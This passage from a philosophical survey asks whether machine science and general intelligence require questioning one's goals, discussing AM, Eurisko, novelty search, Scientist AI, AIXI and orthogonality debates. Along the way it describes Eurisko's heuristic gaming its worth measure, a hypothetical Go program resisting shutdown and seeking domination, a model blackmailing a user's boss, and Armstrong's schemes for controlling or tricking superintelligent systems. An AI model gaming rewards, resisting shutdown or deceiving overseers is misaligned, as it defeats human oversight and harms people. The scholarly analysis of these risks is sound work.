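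The heuristics supplied the reasons. One applies when AM has tested a relation on many examples and it has hardly ever held. For example, AM might test 244 random pairs of lists for equality and find only two equal pairs. The heuristic then suggests looking for a looser relation, because a looser one might be more interesting, and rates this reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 3 × 242/2 = 363. By loosening equality between sets in this way, AM reached the relation "has the same length as", which is a step towards the idea of number.

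AM found prime numbers by a similar route. It had used multiplication to define an operation that gives all the divisors of a number. Another of its heuristics was to look at cases where an operation gives an extreme result, which led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes. AM also proposed studying numbers with as many divisors as possible, an idea Lenat found worth pursuing himself. AM couldn't prove anything, but it conjectured that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes. Lenat writes in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of well-known concepts and theorems in one hour.

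AM chose its own problems and had a reason for each choice, but it could not evaluate whether the reason was good. It stored each reason as an English sentence that it could compare with other sentences but not analyse, so it counted the same reason twice if the wording differed. Lenat had written the rating formulas by hand, and AM could not write new ones.

### Why AM stalled and what Eurisko changed

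After its early successes, AM ran out of good ideas. In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributes this to AM's inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it discovered. It began with rules suited to sets, and when it reached number theory it needed rules about numbers. A mathematician who moves to a new field learns which questions are promising there, but AM had to keep using its original rules.

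This supports the claim that science requires revising the standards behind one's goals, since AM could change its problems but was held back by its fixed ways of judging them. But there is another explanation for AM's early success that makes it less comparable to a mathematician. AM represented concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language LISP, and made new ones by altering that code. Lenat came to think this worked because LISP and mathematics are closely related, so a small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept often produced another useful concept. When he altered the code for heuristics in the same way, the results were almost always useless. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, also discusses this failure to find new heuristics.

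The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure in a post complaining that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, was less critical of the follow-up work, noting that Lenat's attempts to explain and fix AM's problems were unusual in a field that tended to abandon its programs after a few examples. But he agreed that AM had fallen short of its promise, since no generation of "automated super-mathematicians" had followed.

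Lenat tried to fix this with Eurisko, a program that treats its heuristics as concepts, so that it can test, change and replace them. He also divided each heuristic into many labelled parts, so that small changes would more often make sense. If AM stalled only because it couldn't revise its standards, Eurisko should have kept going.

Eurisko's best-known success was at a game in which players design fleets of spaceships and fight with them. Lenat gave Eurisko the rules and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what most players used. Eurisko simulated battles between altered fleets and drew general principles from the differences between winners and losers. One principle was that the best choice is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. Eurisko ended with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and won a tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules,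 and it won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour.

Eurisko won largely by finding loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat says these discoveries have little relevance to real naval design, but he doesn't regard this as a fault because his aim was to win the tournament. If he had been using the game to learn about naval warfare, the fleet would have been a reason to stop trying to win and look for a better model.

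About every twelve hours, he also judged Eurisko's heuristics himself, removing those he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gives himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, adding that neither could have won alone.

In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics. For example, Eurisko found that it is usually worth looking for a fast method before using an inverse even once, because calculating an inverse can take a very long time. But it found no powerful heuristics specific to sets or numbers, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat suggests that elementary mathematics may be too well explored for simple methods to find much more. He had also hoped that Eurisko would improve its procedure for choosing topics and tasks, but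 its attempts always caused errors.

One of the heuristics that Eurisko wrote soon had almost the highest possible worth. Lenat couldn't see why at first, but then found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic led to a valuable discovery. Eurisko's heuristics could alter parts of the program, including any safeguards there, so Lenat put a small amount of code where they couldn't change it.

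The heuristic contributed nothing to mathematics, but it scored very highly on Eurisko's measure of worth because that measure relied on a record that heuristics could change. The episode shows that the ability to revise its standards can make a program worse at research as well as better. Eurisko's protected code partly served the purpose of the fixed core of principles that Worrall wanted for science. It did not need to list final goals, because it only had to stop the program from corrupting its own evidence.

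AM was limited partly because it could not revise its standards. Eurisko could revise its own, but it still depended on Lenat to tell good revisions from bad ones, so being able to revise standards was not enough without good judgement.

### Searching for novelty in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested whether pursuing an objective can make it harder to achieve. They used an evolutionary algorithm to develop controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm tries many candidates, keeps the better ones and makes altered copies of them for the next round.

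In one version, a controller scored better the closer its robot finished to the goal. This measure is sensible in an open room, but the hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and a robot on the correct route first had to move away from the goal. So the algorithm kept the controllers that led into the dead ends and discarded those that had started along the correct route.

In the other version, called novelty search, controllers scored better for finishing where earlier robots had not. The novelty of a finishing place x was its average distance from the k nearest finishing places of other robots:

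novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, yᵢ)

An invented example shows how the two measures differ.

| Where the robot finishes | Distance from the goal | Average distance from the nearest other finishing places |
|---|---|---|
| A crowded dead end | 2 | 0.1 |
| A corridor no robot has reached before | 12 | 3 |

The first measure, closeness to the goal, gives a higher score to the robot in the dead end, while novelty search gives a higher score to the one in the corridor. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, finishing there is no longer novel, so novelty search moves elsewhere. In 39 of 40 runs in the hard maze, novelty search found a controller that reached the goal. Rewarding closeness found one in only 3 runs, and choosing controllers at random did about as well, finding one in 4.

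A search that ignored the goal seems to have found it far more often than a search that pursued it. One could object that novelty is also an objective, since the algorithm scores robots by a formula and does not evaluate whether novelty is worth having. Lehman and Stanley reply that novelty does not specify a particular result to reach, because a place that scores well at first will score badly once other robots have been there.

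Their answer explains why novelty search avoids the dead ends, but the objection is right about final goals. An agent could have the final goal of visiting as many different places as possible. Its utility function would have to depend on the whole history of its search, but could stay the same throughout. An agent using novelty search can therefore keep changing its intermediate targets without having to question its final goal.

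The experimenters had not given up their own objective either. They stopped a run when a robot reached the goal and counted it as a success. They also chose to compare robots by where they finished, which is relevant to getting through a maze. If they had rewarded robots for turning their wheels in new patterns, a robot could have scored well while going nowhere. When they opened the maze's outer wall, robots could always reach new places by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search seldom found the goal.

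Getting closer to the goal was a bad instrumental goal in the hard maze, but the algorithm couldn't stop rewarding it. The failure was in the plan, as it was for the machine that had to finish its first detector.

### Turning curiosity into an objective

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to give machines more of what drives human scientists. They set out ten questions for philosophers and AI researchers. Seven are broadly about how to turn understanding, motivation, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty into something a computer can calculate and try to maximise. The other three are about how machines could teach people what they discover, whether one could automate the philosophy of science, and what people should do once machines can do research without them.

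An AI system that learns to play a computer game may have to make many moves before it scores any points. Programmers can reward it for actions whose results it predicts badly, which leads it to explore. Systems with this kind of artificial curiosity have learned to play many games without using the score.

The effect of such a reward depends on how it measures surprise. Krenn and Champion distinguish two measures. Shannon's surprisal is high when an observation was unlikely, and Bayesian surprise is high when it greatly changes the observer's beliefs. If someone is certain that a coin is fair, every toss has a surprisal of 1 bit and a Bayesian surprise of 0, because she learns nothing about the coin. If she had thought the coin equally likely to be fair or two-headed, a single tail would show her that it was fair, with a Bayesian surprise of 1 bit. A machine that maximised surprisal might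 toss coins forever, while one that maximised Bayesian surprise would stop when it had nothing more to learn.

Programmers at IBM used Bayesian surprise in Chef Watson, a program that invented recipes. The program estimated a dish's novelty by how much the dish would change the program's model of existing recipes, and estimated its pleasantness from data on flavours. It then looked for dishes that did well on both measures, and chefs judged many of the results to be new and good.

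A scientist built along these lines could drop a problem that had become boring and take up a surprising one. Its designers would still have chosen what counted as boring or surprising. Krenn and Champion go further and ask about automating the philosophy of science. They suggest representing different rules for doing research as policies, testing them in simulated worlds, and keeping those that lead to the best discoveries. The machine could then revise its scientific standards, much as Laudan says scientists have done.

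It would need a way to measure which discoveries were best. Krenn and Champion ask what a good measure would be and how to stop policies from exploiting it, as Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic exploited that program's measure of worth. The chemist faced the same regress when choosing between problems. At some point the designers have to supply a measure or leave the judgment to people.

A machine with a fixed objective can find an answer without giving scientists the understanding they want. Krenn and colleagues explain how the main parts of three simplified detectors work, but Krenn and Champion write that after half a year of analysis the team still did not understand the big picture behind the designs. The wider aim of the research was partly to understand why a good detector works, which Urania's score did not include, so Krenn and Champion propose building machines that can teach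 people.

### Predicting which research is worth pursuing

Some programs now recommend topics to human scientists. Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, contrasts programs that carry out research for a given goal, such as AlphaFold2, with programs that help set the agenda. SciMuse, by Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn, is of the second kind and uses a language model to suggest research ideas. Gu and Krenn asked 110 research group leaders to rate 4,400 of its ideas from 1 to 5, and nearly a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or a 5. They then trained other programs to predict such ratings. Even so, Krenn and Champion say they can't yet explain what makes an idea interesting.

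Other programs learn from past papers to predict which concepts scientists will soon combine, or which combinations people will often cite. Khosrowi objects that what scientists are likely to do may differ from what they ought to do. Scientists may combine two topics because both are well funded, or because the people who study them work at well-connected universities. In such cases, a correct prediction reflects funding or university connections and doesn't show that the combination is worth studying.

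Such a program becomes harder to evaluate once people use it. Suppose it lists 100 combinations and scientists study 80 of them in the next five years. That would be an impressive forecast if nobody had seen the list, but if every funding agency had read it, scientists might have studied those combinations because they were on the list. Khosrowi points out that the program could get the same result whether its recommendations were excellent or worthless.

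He distinguishes several effects such a program might have. It could speed up good research that people would have done anyway, lead them to good research they would have missed, or save them from wasting time. It could also lead them into bad research or away from good research. Nobody has measured the balance between these effects, and measuring it would require a way to tell good research from bad that doesn't rely on what scientists choose.

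Khosrowi doubts that people can always fix the goals and values in advance and leave machines to look for research that serves them, because scientists often discover their goals as they go along. Machine-learning researchers, for example, took up many questions about fairness only after their programs had given rise to them. People who had fixed all the goals at the start would have left those questions out.

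This is good evidence that research needs someone who can revise its problems and standards as it proceeds. People could do this instead of the machine, by reviewing its goals every month and giving it new ones. Fairness also mattered to many people before any program learned from data, so the researchers may have been applying an old goal to a new case.

Khosrowi also describes a stricter view, on which a discovery is significant only if humans have played the right part in deciding that it is. On this view, a machine could never set the aims of science, however good its judgement. That would limit the machine's authority without showing that it lacked an ability science requires. Khosrowi takes no position on the view.

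### Research agents in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were using agents based on language models for a large part of their own research. These agents are programs that work through a task in many steps, writing and running code as they go. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct its work and still set the company's research priorities.

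In the same month, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This rapid rise is hard to interpret because Claude worked under human supervision and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Leading a project can also mean choosing the plan for a problem someone else set.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work in machine learning. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the unpublished work rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with a different company's model gave a similar result.

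Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, and the rejections alone don't show what the agents lacked. An agent might do poor research because it can't abandon an assigned question that turns out to be bad, or because it can't recognise a weak result even when it is free to change the question. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same agents twice, once with a fixed question and once with permission to change it. If permission made no difference, the problem would probably be poor judgement. If adding an expert who could only say "this result is weak" made a large difference, that would also suggest poor judgement, because the expert would have added no new goal.

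Eurisko makes the second explanation more plausible, because it could change almost everything and Lenat still had to remove its bad rules every morning. An agent's judgement and its freedom to change its goals may also depend on each other, since an agent that can't recognise a weak result will seldom know when to change its question.

### A scientific AI without goals of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a machine that would help with science without pursuing any goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Its answers would be probabilities that take into account all the theories that fit the data. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid the dangers of a powerful machine that acts on its own goals, and they think explaining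 the world does not require acting in it.

A physicist might ask such a machine how likely it is that neutrinos change type on their way from the Sun, given Davis's measurements. She could then ask which of two detectors would be more likely to settle the matter. The machine would in effect supply the probabilities in the expected-utility formula, and she would supply the utilities by deciding whether the question was worth the money.

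The system's designers would train it to give accurate probabilities, but this would not necessarily make accuracy a goal that it tries to achieve. A thermometer is accurate because of how someone made it, and it does nothing to keep the weather predictable. It is harder to say whether a very capable system would still be like a thermometer after such training, and the proposal depends on the answer.

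If the machine worked as intended, it could do a great deal of science without having any goals to question. Its users would still have to choose what to ask it, and they could revise their questions whenever an answer surprised them. Together, the machine and its users could do everything that Davis and his successors did, though the machine alone could not.

The division may be less clear in practice. No machine could examine more than a small fraction of the possible theories, so something has to determine which ones it considers first and when it stops. If people make all these choices, they will be doing much of the hard work that Lavoisier did when he decided to weigh air. If the machine makes them, it needs some measure of which theories are promising, and AM shows what can happen when a program applies a measure that worked in one field to another and can't revise it.

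## Whether general intelligence includes questioning one's goals

AM could not revise its measure of what was interesting, and this limited the mathematics it could do. Deutsch goes further and argues that a machine unable to criticise its own objectives would lack general intelligence. Other philosophers have used a similar idea against the standard argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

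### Deutsch's argument from criticism

Deutsch uses "thinking" for any process that can create explanatory knowledge, and he identifies general intelligence with thinking in this sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A thinker gets new explanations by guessing them. Adjusting the probabilities of the theories it already has can't produce a new one.
2. There are many more ways of being wrong than of being right, so most guesses start out wrong. A thinker has to criticise its guesses and replace the bad ones.
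3. Its objectives are guesses too. It creates them during its search for understanding and improves them as it goes.
4. If something prevents it from criticising its objectives, it keeps whatever mistakes they contain, and it never reaches the ideas that those mistakes rule out.
5. It is therefore impaired as a thinker, however fast it calculates.

Deutsch contrasts a general intelligence with a chess program. Since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved chess programs by increasingly limiting their search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A general intelligence could also decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent another game. A chess program can't have such ideas, and Deutsch thinks it plays chess well precisely because it can't.

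Deutsch's more recent remark about choosing motivations came in response to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to The Decoder, Altman imagined a future model that solves quantum gravity and explains why it picked that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He said we know that people are general intelligences by "telling their story", and a person's story includes how she came to care about her problems. But a machine with a fixed goal of understanding nature could pass Altman's test. It could truthfully explain that it picked quantum gravity because that looked like the most important gap in existing knowledge.

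The first three steps fit Lavoisier well, since he had to guess what a good account of a reaction would look like. The fourth step is less secure when applied to final goals. A final goal can contain a mistake only if there is something for it to be mistaken about, which Hume denied. A mind with a fixed goal could also still think about ideas that conflict with it. Deutsch says that "the whole space of ideas must be open" to a general intelligence, but a paperclip maker could consider every idea in that space, including the idea that paperclips are pointless, and keep making them.

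Deutsch also argues from prehistory, when people capable of thinking existed for hundreds of thousands of years while their technology hardly changed. He believes that their elders trained them to be unable to deviate from custom, so their creativity went into copying. He infers that a mind forced into a "monomaniacal channel" would be bad at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and so less dangerous than people fear. However, such a culture would have suppressed new tools, styles and theories along with new aims, so we can't infer from its stagnation what suppressing only new aims would do. The writer Matt Ridley emphasises population size as a cause of progress. Deutsch replies that ancient Athens was small compared with the rest of the world. That is a fair point against population as the main cause, but it isn't evidence that obedience caused the stagnation.

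### Two meanings of intelligence in one argument

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument about AI risk like this:

- Premise 1: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
- Premise 2: any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
- Conclusion: superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence like ours, only greater, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence. Because the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

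Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of intelligence in both premises doesn't repair the argument, whichever meaning is chosen. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they model only the game. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to work out that its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology also affect whether it wins.

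Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider frame, where a frame is roughly what an agent treats as relevant to its problem. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point of playing is for both to enjoy themselves. A general who gives up a battle to win the war also moves to a wider frame, while a foot soldier who only follows orders does not.

If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. A machine that can keep widening its frame until it includes the whole world should also be able to notice that its goal is open to question. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason for its thinking to stop before that point.

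The Go program's goal gives it a reason to think about its electricity supply, because doing so may help it win, but seems to give it no such reason to ask whether winning matters. The adult who lets the child win has a reason to ask that only because he already cares about the child more than about the game. Like the general, he never questions a final goal. Müller and Cannon could answer that a program can't know in advance which thoughts will be useful, so it had better not forbid itself any. This is a good reason for a very capable program to be able to think about its goal, but not a reason to expect it to give the goal up.

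### What a Go program could think

Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved Go program, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. They complain that people who warn about AI risk treat four of these as open to the program and the other ten as closed. Some of them, slightly reworded, are:

| Supposedly open | Supposedly closed |
|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank | It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery |
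| If someone turns me off, I can't win | I am responsible for what I do |
| Killing everyone would make me more likely to win | Killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal |
| Dominating the world would help me achieve my goals | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |

Häggström replies that "open" could mean two things. A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether the thought is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them and a superintelligence can do whatever people can. The same argument does not work for strong accessibility, because a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

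Häggström then asks what "killing everyone has negative utility" means. If it refers to the program's own utility function, which counts only games won, it is false, because killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero if all else is equal, including the number of wins. If it means that killing everyone would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, it may well be true, and the program can know this without caring about it.

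The two lists also overlap. One of the supposedly closed thoughts is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and a program whose goal was to win could accept this because inconsistent goals would make it play badly.

Häggström considers Müller and Cannon's four ways in which an intelligent agent might fail to act on better goals. He rules out a superintelligence that can't reflect on its goals, because it would lack an ability that people have. He also rules out one that revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one, because he uses "goal" to mean whatever a machine acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal, which perhaps depends on its design. But he thinks it would hardly ever revise that goal, for Omohundro and Bostrom's reasons.

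The second of these judgments depends on what counts as changing a goal. Under Häggström's rule, someone who sincerely decides to quit smoking but keeps smoking has never changed her goal, though most people would say she changed it but was weak-willed.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maker couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it switched, its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Miller and colleagues similarly note that a machine whose utility function favours one outcome if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false need not change that function when it finds a proof. This description is consistent, but it could explain away any change of goal. Häggström concedes that his answer is slightly circular, because it assumes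 that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Häggström's reply and Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* both rely on the difference between considering a moral claim and being motivated by it. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning.

Moral facts could still change a machine's goals if objective moral truths existed, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would necessarily act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but he accepts that it would defeat most of his case if it were true.

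Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers on two of the three parts. About 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% towards internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement brings motivation, or at least a reason to act. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung points out, people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

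Even internalism may be little help, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Some people talk fluently about right and wrong but feel no pull to act accordingly, and internalists say that these people aren't making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which, as Dung remarks, is "not comforting".

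Müller and Cannon consider another way to rescue the risk argument, by assuming that no goal is better than any other, so that a machine has nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They object that anyone who assumes this can call human extinction bad only by her own standards, and can't discuss the matter with someone who has different ones. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he doubts that there are objective moral truths and still argues about ethics almost every day.

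### AIXI and a formula for intelligence

Defenders of fixed goals also have a mathematical example. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an imaginary agent that receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It chooses each action in the same way:

1. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far.
2. It gives each program a weight, which halves with every extra bit of the program's length, so that simple explanations count for more.
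3. For every plan, it works out the average reward it would get, using these weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

No real computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, but versions with limits on time and program length exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions. The resulting agent would have extremely broad abilities and could have nearly any goal, but it would never change that goal.

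Müller and Cannon had already noted that AIXI's design doesn't allow it to revise its reward. Someone who shares their view can therefore answer that AIXI doesn't reason about its goal at all, so it isn't an example of an agent that reasons about its goal and keeps it. This is correct if it means that AIXI never evaluates its reward by any other standard. But AIXI could still predict what a philosopher would say about its reward, if a correct prediction led to more reward.

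*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes formal agents that, unlike the earlier ones, can change their own future utility functions. By the argument for goal preservation, such an agent will normally keep its goal if it foresees the effects of changing it, so the goal is stable because the agent chooses to keep it. But the agent judges the change only by its current goal, which Deutsch would be unlikely to count as criticism.

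Hutter and Shane Legg turned the same ideas into a definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give it a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which includes a rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The sum covers every environment a program can generate.

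Three environments are enough to see what the formula leaves out. Let their values of K be 1, 2 and 3, so that their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An agent that never questions its rewards gets 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so its score is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.60.

A second agent is just as skilful, but in the third environment it decides that the reward isn't worth having and stops. It gets 0 there, which lowers its score to 0.55. By the formula, it is less intelligent, even if the third environment rewards agents for cruelty. Questioning a reward raises an agent's score only if doing so leads to more reward.

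Some environments might reward an agent for writing well about which goals are worth having. An agent with a very high score would have to do this well too, but it could do so without ever applying what it wrote to its own goals.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, to justify their weights. Under those weights, an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe counts only 1/1,024 as much. If questioning one's goals is mainly useful in complex environments, different weights might favour agents that do it. But the reward would still determine what counted as success.

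### How much of the dispute is about a word

Legg and Hutter write in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that their test, despite a few weaknesses, captures the essentials of machine intelligence. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) doubt that any definition of general machine intelligence can be neutral. They compare intelligence to health, because calling someone healthy or intelligent partly describes the person and partly expresses approval. They call Legg and Hutter's kind of view the "instrumentality thesis" and suggest an alternative view that working out which goals are worth pursuing is itself a form of intelligence. A machine with this ability could form its own opinion of an assigned goal and decide whether and how to resist it.

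Legg and Hutter's definition of general intelligence doesn't include questioning one's goals, but the alternative definition does. To see how much of this disagreement is about more than the word "intelligence", we can describe a machine without using it. Suppose a machine discovers new laws of physics, runs a large company and wins arguments about ethics, all to make paperclips. Someone who says this isn't general intelligence may accept that such a machine could exist, in which case she disagrees with Legg and Hutter only about a word. Or she may mean that no machine with a fixed goal could do all these things, which is a claim about what machines can do.

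People easily move from defining general intelligence to making claims about what it can do. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, an online essay, argues that a machine unable to ask why it was making paperclips would be a collection of specialised programs and not a general intelligence. A commenter replies that most people use the term for any AI that can solve many kinds of problem, whether or not it can question its final goal. The essay's author then makes a claim about abilities, predicting that an army of specialised robots would usually lose to an army of equally fast robots with general intelligence. The author gives no test of this prediction.

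Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would add that the definition of general intelligence has practical effects. A company that defines it as skill at reaching given goals will try to build obedient machines, while one that includes judging goals may build machines that refuse orders. These effects are a good reason to care about the definition, but they don't help establish what a machine with a fixed goal could do.

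### Armstrong's defence of orthogonality

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong avoids the argument over what "intelligence" means by using the word to mean efficiency, the ability to achieve one's goals in many different situations. He defends the orthogonality thesis only for highly intelligent agents, with roughly the same exceptions as Bostrom.

His main method is to spell out what a critic must believe. Suppose someone says that no efficient machine in the real world could have the final goal G. She must then also say that:

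- an imaginary designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to build one,
- a determined human society would fail too, even with a million years to work on it,
- no kind of training or evolution could ever produce one, and
- a rich and determined society couldn't efficiently pursue G itself.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary, especially the last, given the range of things people have organised to do. He also points out that famous scientists have differed widely in their morals and politics, describing Newton as vindictive and Einstein as humanitarian, at least outside his private life. This is weak evidence about final goals, since Newton and Einstein may both have wanted above all to understand nature. But it suggests that being good at physics doesn't make people converge on one moral outlook.

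The argument about the unlimited designer has a gap, because the designer would build whatever machine best served G, and that machine might have a different final goal. A ministry that wants medicines may do best by hiring biologists who love proteins, and for a designer who wants paperclips, the best machine for inventing paperclip factories might be one that cares about physics for its own sake. The critic can also accept that a society could pursue G efficiently, because its members might want G only as a means to something else and still be free to question it.

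### Using a goal-questioner as a tool

Armstrong partly fills this gap by combining two agents into one. In one design, a simple program checks whether G is being achieved and, if not, punishes or deletes a much more intelligent program. The intelligent program's main goal is survival, so it works hard for G. Armstrong compares a milder version to a company, where people do work they don't care about for the pay.

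In another design, an ordinary machine with goal G consults an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. The machine queries the Oracle about the result of each of several possible actions, then takes the action that best achieves G. If anyone can build such an Oracle, an ordinary machine can use superintelligence to pursue almost any goal.

These designs suggest a reply to Deutsch. Suppose he is right that the best physicists question everything, including their final goals. A paperclip maker that needed new physics could build a model of such a physicist, let it think freely, and use its discoveries. The paperclip maker would keep its own goal even if the model physicist gave up one aim after another.

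The reply has limits. Running the model takes computing power, so a free physicist with the same hardware would have more left over for physics. The paperclip maker also has to recognise good work. If the physicist reports that the question was bad and proposes another, the paperclip maker must be able to judge whether the new question is likely to help. Otherwise it will end up supporting whatever the physicist enjoys.

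The physicist might also not cooperate. A mind that questions everything will eventually question why it is working on paperclip factories. Deutsch thinks that thinkers held in this way would be entitled to rebel and that some would. Armstrong admits that a committee of less intelligent overseers could control only a moderately superintelligent machine, because a vastly more intelligent one could trick them. For such a machine, he suggests offering a copy of it a reward for one day's work, switching it off before it can collect, and starting again the next day with a new copy. He concedes that such tricks may or may not work.

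If the arrangement did work, the whole system would do science without ever questioning its final goal, contrary to what Deutsch expects. But one part of it, the physicist, would constantly question its own goals. Someone who believes that science requires such questioning could say that the physicist, not the paperclip maker, was the scientist.

### Whether learning requires particular goals

The arguments so far assume that a machine could acquire its abilities and its goals separately. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning might link them. Railton proposes that an agent's ability to respond to evidence and its ability to respond to moral considerations may have a common root. He cites, among other things, research on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, engineers might not be able to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without seriously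 damaging its other abilities.

Dung replies that a machine can recognise moral considerations without wanting to act on them. He adds that Railton describes what would happen by default and doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. The reply works if Railton's machine learns only an ability. It works less well if the machine can learn to recognise other people's needs only by first caring about them, as a child perhaps does, because the learning would then require a particular goal.

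Dung regards this as the real issue. He argues that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a machine must have certain final goals to acquire certain abilities. Experience with reinforcement learning, in which programmers train a system by rewarding it, suggests otherwise, because a system can become excellent at earning almost any reward, even one that makes no sense. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because doing so earned points. However, the reward can't be too rare, and Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also train a machine to handle complicated tasks in the real world.

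A machine rewarded only for finished paperclips would get no feedback on whether a theory of metals was any good, and might never learn physics. To learn it, the machine might need its designers to reward curiosity or accurate prediction too, and it might then come to value these for their own sake. In that case the orthogonality thesis would need some qualification, but the machine still wouldn't need to ask whether curiosity was worthwhile.

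Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) argues for a closer link. An intelligent agent can't examine every possible course of action. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10^88 ways. An agent therefore needs values to direct its attention. Evolution has given animals many of them, including a dislike of bitter food that makes an animal spit out a berry before it can be poisoned. Large language models have absorbed human values as well as human knowledge from the texts they learned from. Heylighen concludes that such a model, asked to design a paperclip factory, would never propose making paperclips from people. A machine that valued only paperclips would lack this guidance, and the number of possibilities would overwhelm it.

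There are too many possibilities to examine them all, but an agent can still have a single final goal. Chess programs can't search 10^88 games either, and they beat every human player while trying only to win. They use approximate measures of which positions look promising, which are instrumental to winning. Heylighen answers that such rules of thumb work only in narrow fields. That may be so, but an agent could learn different rules for different fields and use them all for one purpose.

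Heylighen's confidence about language models also conflicts with one of his own examples, in which a model trying to save a user's job looks for incriminating information to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent this with further training, but they wouldn't need to if the values in human texts reliably ruled it out. Companies also train these models with rewards, as Dung notes, so the models no longer just predict what people would write.

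Even if Heylighen is right, he has shown only that an intelligent agent needs many values, some of them in conflict, not that it must be able to question them. When a hungry animal becomes frightened, it changes what it is trying to do because one value has temporarily become stronger than another, without asking whether food or safety is worth having.

### Goals that change for the worse

Müller and Cannon conclude that no sound argument yet shows that superintelligent AI threatens human survival. They accept that a very capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. Dung mentions that a machine that isn't superintelligent might be able to overpower humanity by being better than people in a few strategically important areas. If so, a version of the risk argument requires only a machine that has a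 harmful goal and is good enough at things like engineering, planning and persuasion, even if it lacks general intelligence.

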